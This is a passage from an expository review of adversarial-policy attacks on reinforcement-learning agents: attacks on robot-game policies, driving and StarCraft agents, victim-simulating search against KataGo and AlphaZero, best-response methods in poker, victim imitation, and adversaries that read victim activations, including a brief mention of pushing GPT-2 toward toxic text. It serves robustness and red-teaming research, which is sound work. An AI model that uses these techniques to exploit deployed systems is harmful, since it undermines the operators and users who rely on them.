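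The assumption of black-box play against a frozen victim is much easier to accept when the attacker can practise in private on an identical copy. A car that anyone can buy might provide one, if its software is locked against inspection. A downloadable network also provides one, but anyone who has the file can read the weights, so the attacker is choosing to accept the black-box restriction. Gleave and colleagues, for example, had the victims' published weights on their own machines but did not use them to build the attack.

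Freezing the victim does not make a test less realistic when a developer attacks a system before release, because the developer decides when the candidate version changes. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) recommends this kind of testing for safety-critical policies. The victims had done well against normal and random opponents, and the adversaries do not look challenging to a human, so a tester would have struggled to think of them by hand.

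### What "black-box" leaves open

An attacker without access to the victim's weights may still have other information, such as the victim's reward. Zheng and colleagues point out that an earlier black-box attack on single robots used the reward from the victim's training, which an outsider would struggle to obtain. Such a reward often includes extra terms, such as penalties for effort or for hard contact with the ground. Zheng and colleagues replace it with a success signal, which is 1 if the victim completes its task and 0 otherwise. They also withhold the victim's value function, the network that estimates future reward, since developers need it only during training. In a game that one side wins and the other loses, an attacker learns nothing from the success signal that an ordinary opponent would not know. The restriction matters more for a walking robot or a car, where an observer can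 tell whether the journey succeeded but not how the designers scored it.

Attackers also differ in what they observe during a game. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) denies the attacker the victim's architecture, parameters and gradients, but lets it see the victim's observations as well as its own. In the robot games Gleave and colleagues describe, the attacker would then also see the velocities and contact forces of the victim's joints, which an opponent does not normally receive. A real attacker could see these only if the victim's sensor data leaked.

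Jiang and colleagues use the extra information to give the adversary more guidance than a win or a loss. A language model, GPT-4o, writes four candidate reward functions, which can include terms such as a bonus for unbalancing the victim. An adversary trains briefly under each one. GPT-4o then picks the most effective, and the results go into the prompt for the next four. After four rounds, the adversary trains fully on the selected reward. Its success rate in You Shall Not Pass was 80%, compared with 51% when the researchers ran Gleave and colleagues' method themselves.

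A further stage raised the success rate to 85%, but it appears to need access that the stated threat model rules out. Jiang and colleagues find the moments when a mistake hurts the victim most by training a selector that replaces some of the victim's actions with random ones. The finished adversary controls only its own body, but training it this way requires an environment where the attacker can override the victim's actions. An attacker who can only play against the victim has no such environment. Most of the improvement does not depend on this stage, since the success rate had already reached 80% without it.

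In the neutral-agent attack, the adversaries are bystanders, such as a third party's units in the strategy game StarCraft II or other cars on a road. They do not receive the victims' observations, actions or rewards, and during an episode they have only their own partial view. When the episode ends, they learn the outcome and the victims' state. The paper argues that most earlier attacks implicitly gave the adversary more access, because it and the victim shared a view of the whole scene at every step. A shared view is natural for two robots in a small arena but unrealistic for cars on a motorway.

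With so little information, the adversaries cannot calculate a reward as they go. The researchers therefore train a recurrent network to estimate one at each step from the bystander's view, and adjust it until the estimates for an episode add up to the final result:

$$L = \left(R_{\text{final}} - \sum_{t} M(o_t)\right)^2$$

Here $M(o_t)$ is the estimated reward for the bystander's observation at step $t$. The network learns which situations tend to come before a failure, so it gives the adversary feedback throughout the episode.

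In a StarCraft II battle between two groups of eight soldiers, the bystanders cut the victims' win rate from 95% to 8%. In a larger battle with several kinds of unit, it fell from 96% to zero. The victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12% in a motorway simulation and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. The driving figures are hard to interpret because a bystander car can still block a lane or cause a collision. Masking the bystanders from the victims would help separate failures of judgement from obstruction.

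None of these four attackers reads the victim's weights or gradients, and all of them train against a fixed victim. They still have quite different powers:

| Source | Attacker's role | What it observes during a game | Feedback about the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Opponent | Its own body and the victim's joint positions | Who won |
| Zheng and colleagues, two-player games | Opponent | The current state of both players | Whether the victim succeeded |
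| Jiang and colleagues | Opponent | Its own observations and the victim's | Results, plus a tailored reward at each step |
| *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party* | Bystander | Its own partial view | Outcome and victims' state at the end |

### What success and failure imply

Attackers with gray-box or white-box access can also find any weakness that a black-box attack finds, because they can ignore the extra access and run the same attack. This assumes that they can play as many games and that the victim stays fixed for as long.

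The size of the weakness that an attacker's win rate reveals depends on the game. Sumo is symmetric, so its value is zero, and winning 88% of games puts the first victim's exploitability at 0.76 or more on the scale from −1 to 1. The 62% result gives a bound of 0.24 for the second victim, and the 45% result gives no useful bound for the third. The value of You Shall Not Pass is unknown because nobody knows how often a perfect blocker would stop a perfect runner. If that rate were 86%, the runner could be playing perfectly and still lose that often.

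The comparison with the normal blocker does allow a weaker conclusion. Count a blocker's win as 1 and a loss as 0, and write $\pi_o$ for the normal blocker. The adversary's result exceeds the value of the game by at most the runner's exploitability. The normal blocker's result falls short of the value by at most its own exploitability. Adding the two gives

$$0.86 - 0.47 = 0.39 \le \mathrm{Expl}(\pi_v) + \mathrm{Expl}(\pi_o)$$

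So even hundreds of millions of steps of self-play had not brought the runner and its training partner close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its policy alone.

A failed black-box attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, as results in the game You Shall Not Pass show. Gleave and colleagues won 86% of games with their best run. An independent reimplementation, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, won 71%. Zheng and colleagues won about 60% with the same method, and Jiang and colleagues won 51%, hardly better than the normal blocker's 47%. Some of the spread may come from picking the best of several runs, since reinforcement learning results vary widely between runs. A researcher who had seen only the 51% could easily have concluded that the runner was fairly robust.

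Zheng and colleagues raised their figure from 60% to 84% without additional access by giving the adversary a bonus for reaching situations that its earlier versions had rarely visited. They reduced the bonus later in training so that winning took priority. They compare this with the 76% reported for an attack by Gong and colleagues that uses the victim's value function, so in this case better exploration helped more than better access.

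The new adversary intercepts the runner, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a natural blocking skill, so some of its extra wins may come from playing the game well rather than from confusing the victim. Their experiments on single robots avoid this ambiguity because the attacker only slightly perturbs the victim's input. On a walking task with only a success signal, an older attack lowered the victim's average score from 0.95 to 0.85, while one of the new attacks lowered it to −0.04 under the same limits.

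An adversary's initial weights can also decide whether training succeeds. Gleave and colleagues kept training normal opponents, which already won many of their games, against the frozen victims. These opponents did not improve, although adversaries trained from random weights went on to beat most of the same victims. Gleave attributes this to a local equilibrium between the normal opponents and the victims, where no small change to the opponents' play helped. He told Filan he also suspected that training from random weights missed other adversarial policies, because most first steps from a random policy do not lead to one that can beat a capable victim.

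## Simulating the victim's moves and search

The robot adversaries could learn how a victim reacts to a pose only by trying the pose in a game. An attacker with gray-box access can instead run a copy of the victim's network to see how likely each reply is, even in a position that has not come up yet. In Go, this lets an adversary look ahead through the replies the victim would probably make, rather than those a good player should make.

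Wang and colleagues built their attack on KataGo around this kind of look-ahead, and Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method for poker and Go at about the same time. Accurate prediction of the victim matters a great deal for some attacks and hardly at all for others.

### Searching against one particular opponent

An ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent evaluates positions as the searcher does, so once it finds a strong reply to one of the searcher's moves, it spends little more time on that move.

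This makes ordinary search poor at setting traps. Suppose an adversary is losing and can try trap A or trap B. Each trap wins the game unless the victim finds the one correct reply. The victim's network, playing without search, falls for trap A 99% of the time and for trap B 90% of the time. An ordinary search that has found the correct replies rejects both traps. A search that simulates the victim's replies with the victim's own network gives trap A a 99% chance of winning and plays it.

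Wang and colleagues call their version Adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS. MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search, the usual name for the search in AlphaZero and KataGo. The simplest variant is A-MCTS-S, where S stands for "sample". It adds one position to the tree at a time, as KataGo does, but the rule for walking down the tree depends on whose turn it is. From position $x$, the next step is

$$
\begin{cases}
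\displaystyle \arg\max_c \; V(c) + \alpha\, P(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)} & \text{if the adversary is to move} \\[2ex]
\text{a random draw from } \pi_v(\cdot \mid x) & \text{if the victim is to move}
\end{cases}
$$

The first line is almost the same rule that KataGo uses, with $P(c)$ and the estimates behind $V(c)$ coming from the adversary's own network. $S(x)$ and $S(c)$ count the positions in the tree from $x$ or $c$ downwards, and $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. In the second line, the search draws a reply with the probabilities that the victim's network gives, without calculating how good the reply is for either player, so the average for trap A settles near a 99% chance of winning.

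The counts and averages leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. This is probably because the adversary's network learns only from positions where the adversary is to move, so its estimates for the victim's turns would be unreliable.

A-MCTS-S needs only the victim's move probabilities, not its estimate of who is winning. The adversaries normally use 600 visits per move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that about 300 of these call the victim's network. Wang and colleagues' measurements show that the 2022 KataGo network takes about 48 times as much computation per position as the adversary's much smaller network. Predicting the victim therefore accounts for about 98% of the adversary's computation during a game.

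### More accurate predictions

A-MCTS-S predicts the victim's replies slightly wrongly even when the victim doesn't search. A Go board looks the same game-wise after a rotation or a reflection, which gives eight equivalent versions of every position, but KataGo's network doesn't treat all eight identically. When KataGo plays without search, and at the first position of any search, it averages the network's output over a random set $G$ of these versions:

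$$\hat{\pi}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} g^{-1}\, \pi_v(g\,x)$$

KataGo computes move probabilities with the board in different orientations, turns the results back to the original orientation and averages them. The variant A-MCTS-S++ copies this step, which can require up to eight times as much computation per prediction. The extra computation doesn't seem worthwhile, since the original cyclic adversary did no better with A-MCTS-S++ than with A-MCTS-S against a victim with 4,096 visits.

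Both of these variants assume that the victim plays straight from its network, so their predictions are much less accurate when the victim searches. A-MCTS-R (R for "recursive") removes this source of error. Whenever its look-ahead reaches the victim's turn, it runs a complete search of the kind the victim would run and uses the result as the predicted reply. If the attacker copies the victim's number of visits and other settings, the prediction is as good as it can be, though it can still be wrong because KataGo's search has some randomness.

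A-MCTS-R also requires more access than A-MCTS-S. The attacker needs the victim's value estimates as well as its move probabilities, and must know how the victim's search works and how much it searches. For KataGo, all of this is public except the settings a particular operator chooses. A service that showed users only the network's top moves might give an attacker enough access for A-MCTS-S but not for A-MCTS-R.

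The main obstacle is the cost. An adversary with $m$ visits that simulates $n$ victim visits at each of the victim's turns adds up to $m \times n$ visits per move. With 600 adversary visits and 100 simulated victim visits, that is

$$600 \times 100 = 60{,}000$$

This is modest if the real victim uses a million visits, but simulating all million would take 600 million. Wang and colleagues count all 600 adversary visits. If only half of them fall on the victim's turns, the simulation needs about half as much computation, which doesn't change the comparison much. They also propose training a separate network to predict the victim's moves, which would take less computation.

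### Win rates against KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained both the passing adversary and the original cyclic adversary with A-MCTS-S. Against the undefended 2022 KataGo network, with 600 visits per move for the adversary, the results were:

| Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 1 (no search) | 99.9% | 1,048 |
| Cyclic | 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
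| Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Cyclic | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Even at that setting, KataGo lost most of its games.

These results are more surprising because predicting the opponent badly should be a serious handicap. In the last row, the adversary chose its moves by predicting a program that doesn't search, while its real opponent examined ten million positions before each move. The cyclic adversary can apparently tolerate this mismatch because KataGo's search relies on the same network, which evaluates the ring-shaped group incorrectly. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. If the search rarely corrects the network's error about the ring, predictions from the network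 alone will be roughly right in the positions that decide the game.

The fall in win rate from 4,096 visits to a million is too large to be chance, but the further fall from 82% to 72% could easily be, with only 50 games in each match. To finish the games in a reasonable time, KataGo also ran 10 threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. Splitting the same number of visits among more threads tends to weaken play, so the last row may slightly understate how much ten million visits would help a victim that had time to use them one after another.

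### What a better prediction is worth

The benefit of accurate prediction is clearest with the passing adversary, which Wang and colleagues had trained only against KataGo without search. They then tested it with 200 visits per move against KataGo with 8. The same trained network won 15.3% of games with A-MCTS-S and 87.8% with A-MCTS-R, which simulated all 8 of KataGo's visits. The victim was also the same, so the whole difference of about 72 percentage points came from predicting KataGo's search during play.

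Spending the computation on a deeper A-MCTS-S search instead did not raise the adversary's win rate against KataGo with 8 visits. With more visits and the same simple prediction, the adversary looked further ahead but still assumed that KataGo would pass in positions where even a small search would keep it from passing.

Exact prediction stops helping by 16 victim visits, where the passing adversary won only 8% of games with A-MCTS-R. The adversary was simulating the search in full, so prediction error can't explain that result. At 16 visits, KataGo's search usually finds that passing would lose, and predicting this doesn't give the adversary another way to win. The 8% doesn't prove that the passing weakness had gone, because an adversary trained from the start against a searching victim might still find positions in which KataGo passes.

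How much A-MCTS-R helped the cyclic adversary depended on how far training had progressed. An older checkpoint, trained against victims with at most 256 visits, won all its games with A-MCTS-R but lost some with A-MCTS-S++. The final cyclic adversary gained nothing from A-MCTS-R against victims with up to 128 visits. It already did so well with A-MCTS-S that it had little room to improve, so this result is weak evidence about whether prediction would matter against a harder victim.

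Full games with A-MCTS-R against a high-search victim would have taken too much compute. Wang and colleagues instead looked at the adversary's nine losses in 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. A Go expert on the team found that in five of the nine, the adversary had reached a winning position by surrounding the ring, then made a mistake that let KataGo escape. The researchers returned to the last winning position in each of these five games and checked how much of the victim's search the adversary had to simulate to find a correct move.

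| Simulated victim visits | Extra visits per move | Compared with the victim's own search | Positions repaired, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the bare network) | – | – | 0 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 0.6% | 2 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 6% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 600,000 | 60% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 6 million | 6 times | 4 |
| 100,000 | 60 million | 60 times | 5 |

Most of the benefit came from simulating 100 visits, which repaired three positions with a small fraction of the computation the victim itself used. The last two positions needed far more computation than the victim used. If those first three repairs had all led to wins, the adversary's win rate would have risen from 82% to 88%.

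That estimate is probably optimistic. The researchers tested only positions in which A-MCTS-S++ had already failed, so changing the search could improve the result but was very unlikely to worsen it. They did not check whether A-MCTS-R would have lost any of the 41 games that the adversary won. A separate test avoids this problem by playing complete games. A weaker version of the adversary, with 128 visits, played KataGo with 8,192 visits and simulated various fractions of KataGo's search. The adversary's win rate tended to rise with more simulation, but not steadily, and each setting had only 48 games. Partial simulation seems likely to help against strong victims, but nobody has measured by how much.

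### Victim search as a defence

In each of these tests, the adversary did worse as the victim searched more, which suggests that search makes the victim more robust. But more search also makes the victim harder to predict, so the adversary could have done worse partly because it predicted the victim's moves less accurately.

Suppose the victim in the earlier two-trap example now searches before each move, and so falls for trap A only 40% of the time and trap B 80% of the time. An adversary using A-MCTS-S still predicts that trap A works 99% of the time, so it plays trap A and wins 40% of games. With an accurate prediction, it would play trap B and win 80%. The adversary's measured win rate has fallen by 59 points, from 99% to 40%, but the win rate of the best available attack has fallen by only 19 points, from 99% to 80%. The other 40 points are lost because the adversary's prediction is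 wrong.

The passing adversary's results have the same pattern. With A-MCTS-S, its win rate fell from 100% without search to about 15% at 8 visits. A-MCTS-R recovered most of the loss. A developer who had tested only A-MCTS-S, which needs less compute, would have wrongly concluded that 8 visits nearly solved the problem. At 16 visits, that conclusion would have been mostly right, at least for this adversary.

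Wang and colleagues name two further complications. A victim that searches much more than those the adversary trained against behaves in ways unfamiliar to the adversary, which may then do worse even if the victim is no better at defending itself. The original cyclic adversary trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits, and the ten-million-visit victim searched about 76 times as much. A victim with more search might also form ring-shaped groups less often, so it would lose fewer games without having learned to defend the rings it does form.

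To get around these problems, the researchers took the adversary out of the test. They collected ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits against an older cyclic adversary, and found the last position in each game from which it could still have won. They then ran KataGo on these fixed positions with more search and checked whether its preferred move was a winning one:

| KataGo's visits | Positions in which it preferred a winning move, out of 10 |
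|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

Prediction errors cannot produce the improvement, because no attacker has to predict anything here. The first row is zero because the researchers selected positions where KataGo had gone wrong. Some of the early improvement may therefore be luck, since a second search with the same number of visits could also have found a few of the right moves. Luck less easily explains the continued rise up to 500,000 visits, so search seems to improve KataGo's judgement of these positions.

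The adversary can respond by making its trap harder to foresee. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of the ring in 25 games won by the older adversary and 25 won by the final one against KataGo with ten million visits. The average was 6.4 moves for the older adversary and 8.4 for the final one, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. When the delay is longer, KataGo has to look further ahead to see the danger. The final adversary probably learned to prefer such positions while training against victims with more search, but the delay would also be longer if KataGo with ten million visits escaped the shorter traps and lost only to the longer ones.

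No practical amount of search can detect some of the later traps. The researchers took five positions from games in which the adversary had beaten KataGo playing with a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move, but it chose a losing move in all five. This shows that the weakness can survive a thousandfold increase in search, and that the failure in these positions lies with the victim. It doesn't show how often such traps occur, because the positions came only from games that KataGo had lost.

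Search is therefore a partial defence whose value depends on the attack. A few visits are enough to defend against the passing adversary, but the cyclic adversary still wins most games even when the victim uses too much search for ordinary play. Reporting only a fixed adversary's win rate against victims with increasing amounts of search will tend to overstate how much the search protects them.

### The approximate best response method

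Timbers and colleagues train an approximate best response with an algorithm called ISMCTS-BR, which combines deep reinforcement learning with a search that uses the opponent's policy. ISMCTS stands for information-set Monte Carlo tree search, a version of tree search for games with hidden information, and BR stands for best response.

An information set is the set of game states a player cannot tell apart. In poker, it covers every hand the opponent could be holding, given the cards and bets the player has seen. Each step of the search begins by filling in the hidden cards. The rest of the step works much like A-MCTS-S, taking the opponent's moves from the opponent's policy.

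Filling in the cards is where poker differs from Go, because the search has to deal them in the proportions that this opponent's betting implies. Write $h$ for a possible hidden hand and $b$ for the bets so far. Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(h \mid b) = \frac{\Pr(h)\,\Pr(b \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} \Pr(h')\,\Pr(b \mid h')}$$

$\Pr(b \mid h)$ is the probability that the opponent would have bet this way with hand $h$. The attacker can read this probability from the opponent's policy.

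A small example shows what the exact calculation is worth. Suppose the deck has a jack, a queen and a king, and the attacker holds the queen. The opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. It bets whenever it has the king, and one time in ten when it has the jack. After a bet, the probability of a king is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{10}{11}$$

Suppose the pot is 3 chips and calling costs 1. Calling wins 3 chips against the jack and loses 1 against the king, so on average it loses $10/11 - 3/11 = 7/11$ of a chip, and the attacker should fold. A search that dealt the two cards equally often would estimate an average gain of 1 chip and would call every time. Even with a perfect model of how the opponent plays each hand, it would lose money because it would not account for what the bet reveals about the hand.

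Earlier versions of this search did not deal cards according to the opponent's betting, and Timbers and colleagues note that they do not converge to the exact best response even with unlimited search. The exact version requires more access than watching games provides, because the attacker must know what the opponent would do with every hand it could still have, including those it doesn't hold. In Texas hold'em, an attacker who sees only its own two cards has 1,225 such hands to check. The method therefore works only in games where the list of possible hidden states is short enough to keep in memory.

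An attacker who sees only the opponent's moves, not their probabilities, could use the method with a weaker model. Timbers and colleagues suggest asking for a move repeatedly in the same situation and counting the answers, or training a network to imitate the opponent. Counting is simple but slow, because the attacker needs an estimate for every situation in the search. If the opponent chooses a move half the time, an estimate from a hundred answers has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The attacker must also be able to put the opponent in the same situation repeatedly, which someone who merely plays against it cannot do.

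The researchers checked the method in small games, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Against opponents fairly close to perfect play, it found between 95% and 99.9% of the true value. Its results in full-sized poker are harder to judge. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit Texas hold'em, it won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The older poker-specific search had won 522 or 763 from the original Slumbot, depending on which bet sizes it considered, but it won as much as 4,020 when its users made it play passively for the first two betting rounds. Both methods had full access to their opponent's policy, so even an attacker with full access can miss a large part of a victim's exploitability.

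### Approximate best response in Go

Go has no hidden information, so ISMCTS-BR reduces to an ordinary tree search that takes the opponent's replies from the opponent's policy. Timbers and colleagues attacked copies of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move. Running all 800 at each of the victim's turns would have taken a lot of compute, so the attack predicted the victim's moves from its policy network alone. A-MCTS-S uses the same shortcut and has the same error when the victim searches.

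The attack targeted two AlphaZero agents whose value networks had learned differently. One learned from the final results of games, as in the original AlphaZero, and the other from estimates made 25 steps later in the game. The second agent was the better player, winning about 77% of their games against each other. It also looked easier to exploit, since the attack won roughly 40% of games against it and 20% against the first.

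Those two figures are weak evidence about exploitability, because both are below 50%. The attack improved greatly once the researchers trained it first against a victim with one simulation and then raised the number in stages to 800. The earlier attack was evidently far from the best response, so the difference between the two agents might partly reflect how hard each was to learn against.

Two papers report the improved figure differently. In the 2022 conference version, Timbers and colleagues write that training in stages gave results "around 90%", but don't specify how much search the victim used for that figure. Wang and colleagues cite a plot from the 2022 preprint of the same work for two figures, 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. The difference changes the lower bound on exploitability, which is 0.80 for a 90% win rate but only 0.30 for 65%. The 65% figure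 is safer to use for the 800-visit victim.

AlphaZero's strength at that setting is also uncertain. The agent is proprietary and has never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly through other programs, and estimated its strength as somewhere between about the top 300 human players and slightly superhuman. The attack on KataGo is therefore better evidence that a clearly superhuman Go program can fail this way, but the AlphaZero result is independent evidence that the method works on another agent.

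### Access during training and during play

Gray-box attacks on Go programs use the victim's network both in training and during a match. Before each move in a training game, the adversary runs a search that uses this network to predict the victim's replies. The adversary's policy network then learns to imitate the moves the search selected.

Training on the search results moves information about the victim into the adversary's own weights. If the search keeps finding that a certain shape leads KataGo into a mistake, the adversary's policy network will learn to favor that shape even without search. The adversary starts with random weights, since copying the victim's weights would require white-box access, so all its information about the victim comes from these games and searches. KataGo's training method also has the network predict extra details, such as who will own each point at the end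 of the game. The adversary loses nearly all its games early in training, and these predictions let it learn something useful even from those losses.

An attacker might have access to the victim's network during training but not during the match. A tournament might forbid players to run other software, for example, or a company might withdraw public access to a model it still uses. Tseng and colleagues trained a new cyclic adversary against the KataGo network that they had retrained through nine rounds of attack and defence. The adversary won 81% of games against that network at 512 visits. It still won 13% when it played without search, and so without consulting the victim's network.

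A victim at 512 visits is well above the level that Tseng and colleagues count as superhuman, so an ordinary weak player would win almost no games against it. The adversary's 13% win rate is good evidence that training had stored part of the attack in its weights. That rate could still matter to an attacker who needs only one success. If the games were independent, the adversary would have about a 75% chance of winning at least one of ten games.

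The drop from 81% to 13% reflects more than the loss of play-time access, because turning off the search removed all of the adversary's look-ahead as well as its predictions of the victim. An adversary that kept its 600 visits and predicted its opponent with some other network would probably have done better than 13%. Testing that version would show how much of the drop came from losing the victim's network. Games against other Go programs come close to this test, because the adversary still predicts KataGo's replies while playing a different opponent. But in those games the opponent's weaknesses change along with the quality of the prediction.

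An attacker can also have better access during play than in training. The passing adversary trained against KataGo without search, and the researchers simulated KataGo's search only in the evaluation, when they switched to A-MCTS-R. That change alone raised the adversary's win rate at 8 victim visits from 15% to 88%. An attacker without enough compute to simulate a search throughout training may still have enough to do so in the few games that matter.

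## Imitating the victim or reading its internals

The attackers of KataGo and AlphaZero could run the victim's network. An attacker who can't do this can record the victim's actions and train a second network to predict them. An attacker with the weights can also feed the victim's internal activations into the adversary. To measure how much this information helps, researchers have to compare adversaries that train equally long against the same victim and differ only in the information they receive about it.

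If both players see the whole state $s$ and the frozen victim has no memory, knowledge of the victim can't raise the adversary's best possible win rate. The victim's move probabilities, its estimate of who is winning and all its activations are fixed functions of $s$, so any policy that uses them can be rewritten as one that uses only $s$ and wins exactly as often. The knowledge can still make a good policy much easier to find. A game gives the adversary a single result to learn from, whereas each of the victim's moves is a separate example for a network that predicts moves. The limit on win rate doesn't apply to victims with memory, like several of the robots, because their internals also carry information about the past that the current state lacks.

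### Predicting the victim's next action

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) tests imitation in the same four robot games that Gleave and colleagues used. It uses generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains an imitator to predict the victim's actions and a discriminator to distinguish those predictions from the victim's real actions. Given a state and an action, the discriminator outputs $D(s, a_v)$, an estimated probability that the action came from the victim. The imitator's reward is $\log D(s, a_v)$, so it improves by producing actions that the discriminator rates as likely to be the victim's.

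The adversary receives the imitator's prediction $\tilde a_v$ as an extra input, so its policy changes from $\pi_a(a \mid s)$ to $\pi_a(a \mid s, \tilde a_v)$. Training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary plays the frozen victim, and the attacker records the states and the victim's actions.
2. The discriminator learns to separate the victim's actions from the imitator's.
3. The imitator learns to fool the updated discriminator.
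4. The adversary learns from the games by PPO or a similar algorithm, using the new imitator's predictions.

A second version changes the imitator's reward to $\log D(s, a_v) - r_a(s)$, where $r_a$ is the adversary's reward. Early in training, the imitator has few recorded actions to copy. The extra term pushes it towards actions that hurt the adversary, so the adversary prepares for a slightly stronger victim than the real one.

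The attack is black-box, but it needs more information than the attack by Gleave and colleagues, whose adversary never used a record of the victim's actions. In these games, an action is a set of forces on the victim's joints, which someone watching a real robot would have to infer from its movements. Go doesn't require this inference because every move is public.

### What the imitator added

Bui and colleagues played 1,000 games for each figure below. They compared their adversaries with Bansal's normal opponents, with the method of Gleave and colleagues, and with a later method by Guo and colleagues that rewards the adversary both for its own success and for the victim's failure.

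| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave's method | Guo's method | With imitator | With strengthened imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Guo's method is the fairest comparison for the plain imitator because both give the adversary the same goal. Imitation helped in two games, made no difference in Sumo Ants and hurt in You Shall Not Pass. Results with Gleave's method vary so much between research groups that a change of 5 or 10 points could easily come from the training run.

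The 37-point gain in Sumo Humans is harder to dismiss. Most of it came from turning draws into wins, since the share of games the adversary won or drew rose only from 77% to 88%. A victim in these matches could get a draw by dropping to the ground without touching its opponent. Gleave and colleagues had counted such a fall as a loss, so their sumo figures aren't comparable with these.

To check whether the adversary was using the predictions, Bui and colleagues set the part of its input that describes the victim to zero. In Sumo Humans, the adversary trained by Guo's method fell from 36% wins to 1%, while the one with the plain imitator fell only from 73% to 69%. The second adversary could still get some information about the victim's position from the imitator, which makes its predictions from the state. It might also have learned a routine that works whatever the victim does. Removing the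 prediction and leaving the rest of the input intact would distinguish these explanations. The zeroing test is uninformative in Kick and Defend, where it changed no opponent's win rate, including the normal goalie's.

Results in the game You Shall Not Pass allow a rough comparison of imitation with other improvements to Gleave's method. Bui and colleagues gained at most 11 points with imitation, while Jiang and colleagues gained 29 with tailored rewards and Zheng and colleagues gained 24 with an exploration bonus. Neither of the latter two methods used a model of the victim. The adversary's main difficulty in this game seems to be finding the right behaviour to try, and predicting the runner's next step does little to help with that.

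### Why the imitator's data keep changing

Ordinary imitation learning uses a fixed set of recordings. An attacker imitating a victim needs new recordings as the adversary trains, because the victim's policy is fixed but the situations it faces depend on the adversary. For example, recordings of a runner facing a standing blocker are little help in predicting how the runner reacts to a blocker lying on the ground. Once the adversary learns to lie down, the imitator must learn from recordings of that situation. Its new predictions then change how the adversary plays, which changes the data again.

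Bui and colleagues prove that this process settles if the adversary does. Suppose the imitator trained against an adversary with policy $\pi_a$ and then has to predict the victim's behaviour against the final adversary, $\pi_a^*$. Its score on the imitation objective differs from the best achievable score by at most

$$2K \max_s \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_a(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_a^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)}$$

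$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The constant $K$ is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, $2K$ is above 20,000. Even a divergence of 0.0001 allows an error of more than 200, so the bound guarantees very little until the adversary has almost stopped changing. The theorem explains why the imitator can eventually become accurate, but it doesn't give the number of games needed.

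### Feeding the victim's activations to the adversary

Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, ran a more direct test of what access is worth. Their game was Google Research Football, in which each agent controls a team of 11 players and sees the positions of both teams and the ball. They trained 20 victims for 50 million time steps each, first against a scripted opponent and then against one another. They then trained four kinds of adversary against these frozen victims, also for 50 million steps. All four saw the game, and they differed in what else they received at each step:

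- The black-box control received nothing else.
- The "action and value" adversary received the victim's probability for each action and its estimate of how well it was doing.
- The "latent" adversary received the activations of the last layer before the victim's outputs.
- The "full" adversary received all of this information.

Each input could plausibly help the adversary. The action probabilities show what the victim is likely to do next. In a zero-sum game, negating the victim's value estimate gives the adversary a value estimate that it would otherwise have to learn from scratch. The activations contain the victim's internal representation of the position.

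After 5 million steps, the two adversaries that read activations scored as many net points per game as the black-box control did after 50 million, and they were still ahead at the end. One-sided tests against the control gave p-values of 0.00001 for the latent adversary, 0.00002 for the full one and 0.006 for the one that saw only actions and values. So it helped to read the victim's outputs, which a gray-box attacker could also do, and it helped more to read its activations.

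Casper and colleagues did not give any adversary the activations of a different trained player, which makes the result harder to interpret. A network trained for 50 million steps of football has learned to detect the important features of the game, which would help any beginner. Some of the tenfold saving may therefore come from access to those features rather than from knowledge of this victim's weaknesses. The researchers also count any policy that makes the victim fail as adversarial, so some of the adversaries may simply have learned to play better football.

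This kind of adversary needs the activations during the match as well as in training, because they are part of its input. Casper and colleagues therefore see the method mainly as a tool for developers, who always have the weights, unlike most attackers. The advantage was also smaller in their other experiments. They trained policies to push GPT-2, a small language model, towards toxic text by altering its activations. Policies that could read the activations learned faster than those that couldn't, but both ended with similar results. In a simulated running task, training an agent against a white-box adversary made it no more robust than training it against a black-box one.

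### A learned model of the victim inside a search

Wang and colleagues propose, but did not test, a method called A-MCTS-VM (VM stands for "victim model") that combines imitation with white-box access. The attacker copies the victim's network and trains the copy further on games between the victim and the adversary, so that it predicts the moves the victim actually plays. The adversary's search then draws the victim's replies from this copy. Evaluating the copy takes as much compute as evaluating the original network, but the copy can learn to predict moves that the victim finds by searching, which take a lot of compute to simulate exactly.

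An attack that starts from a copy of the victim's weights is white-box. The adversary uses the copy only for predictions, but training it further requires access to the weights. Starting from them helps because the copy already predicts how the victim plays without search, so it only has to learn what search changes.

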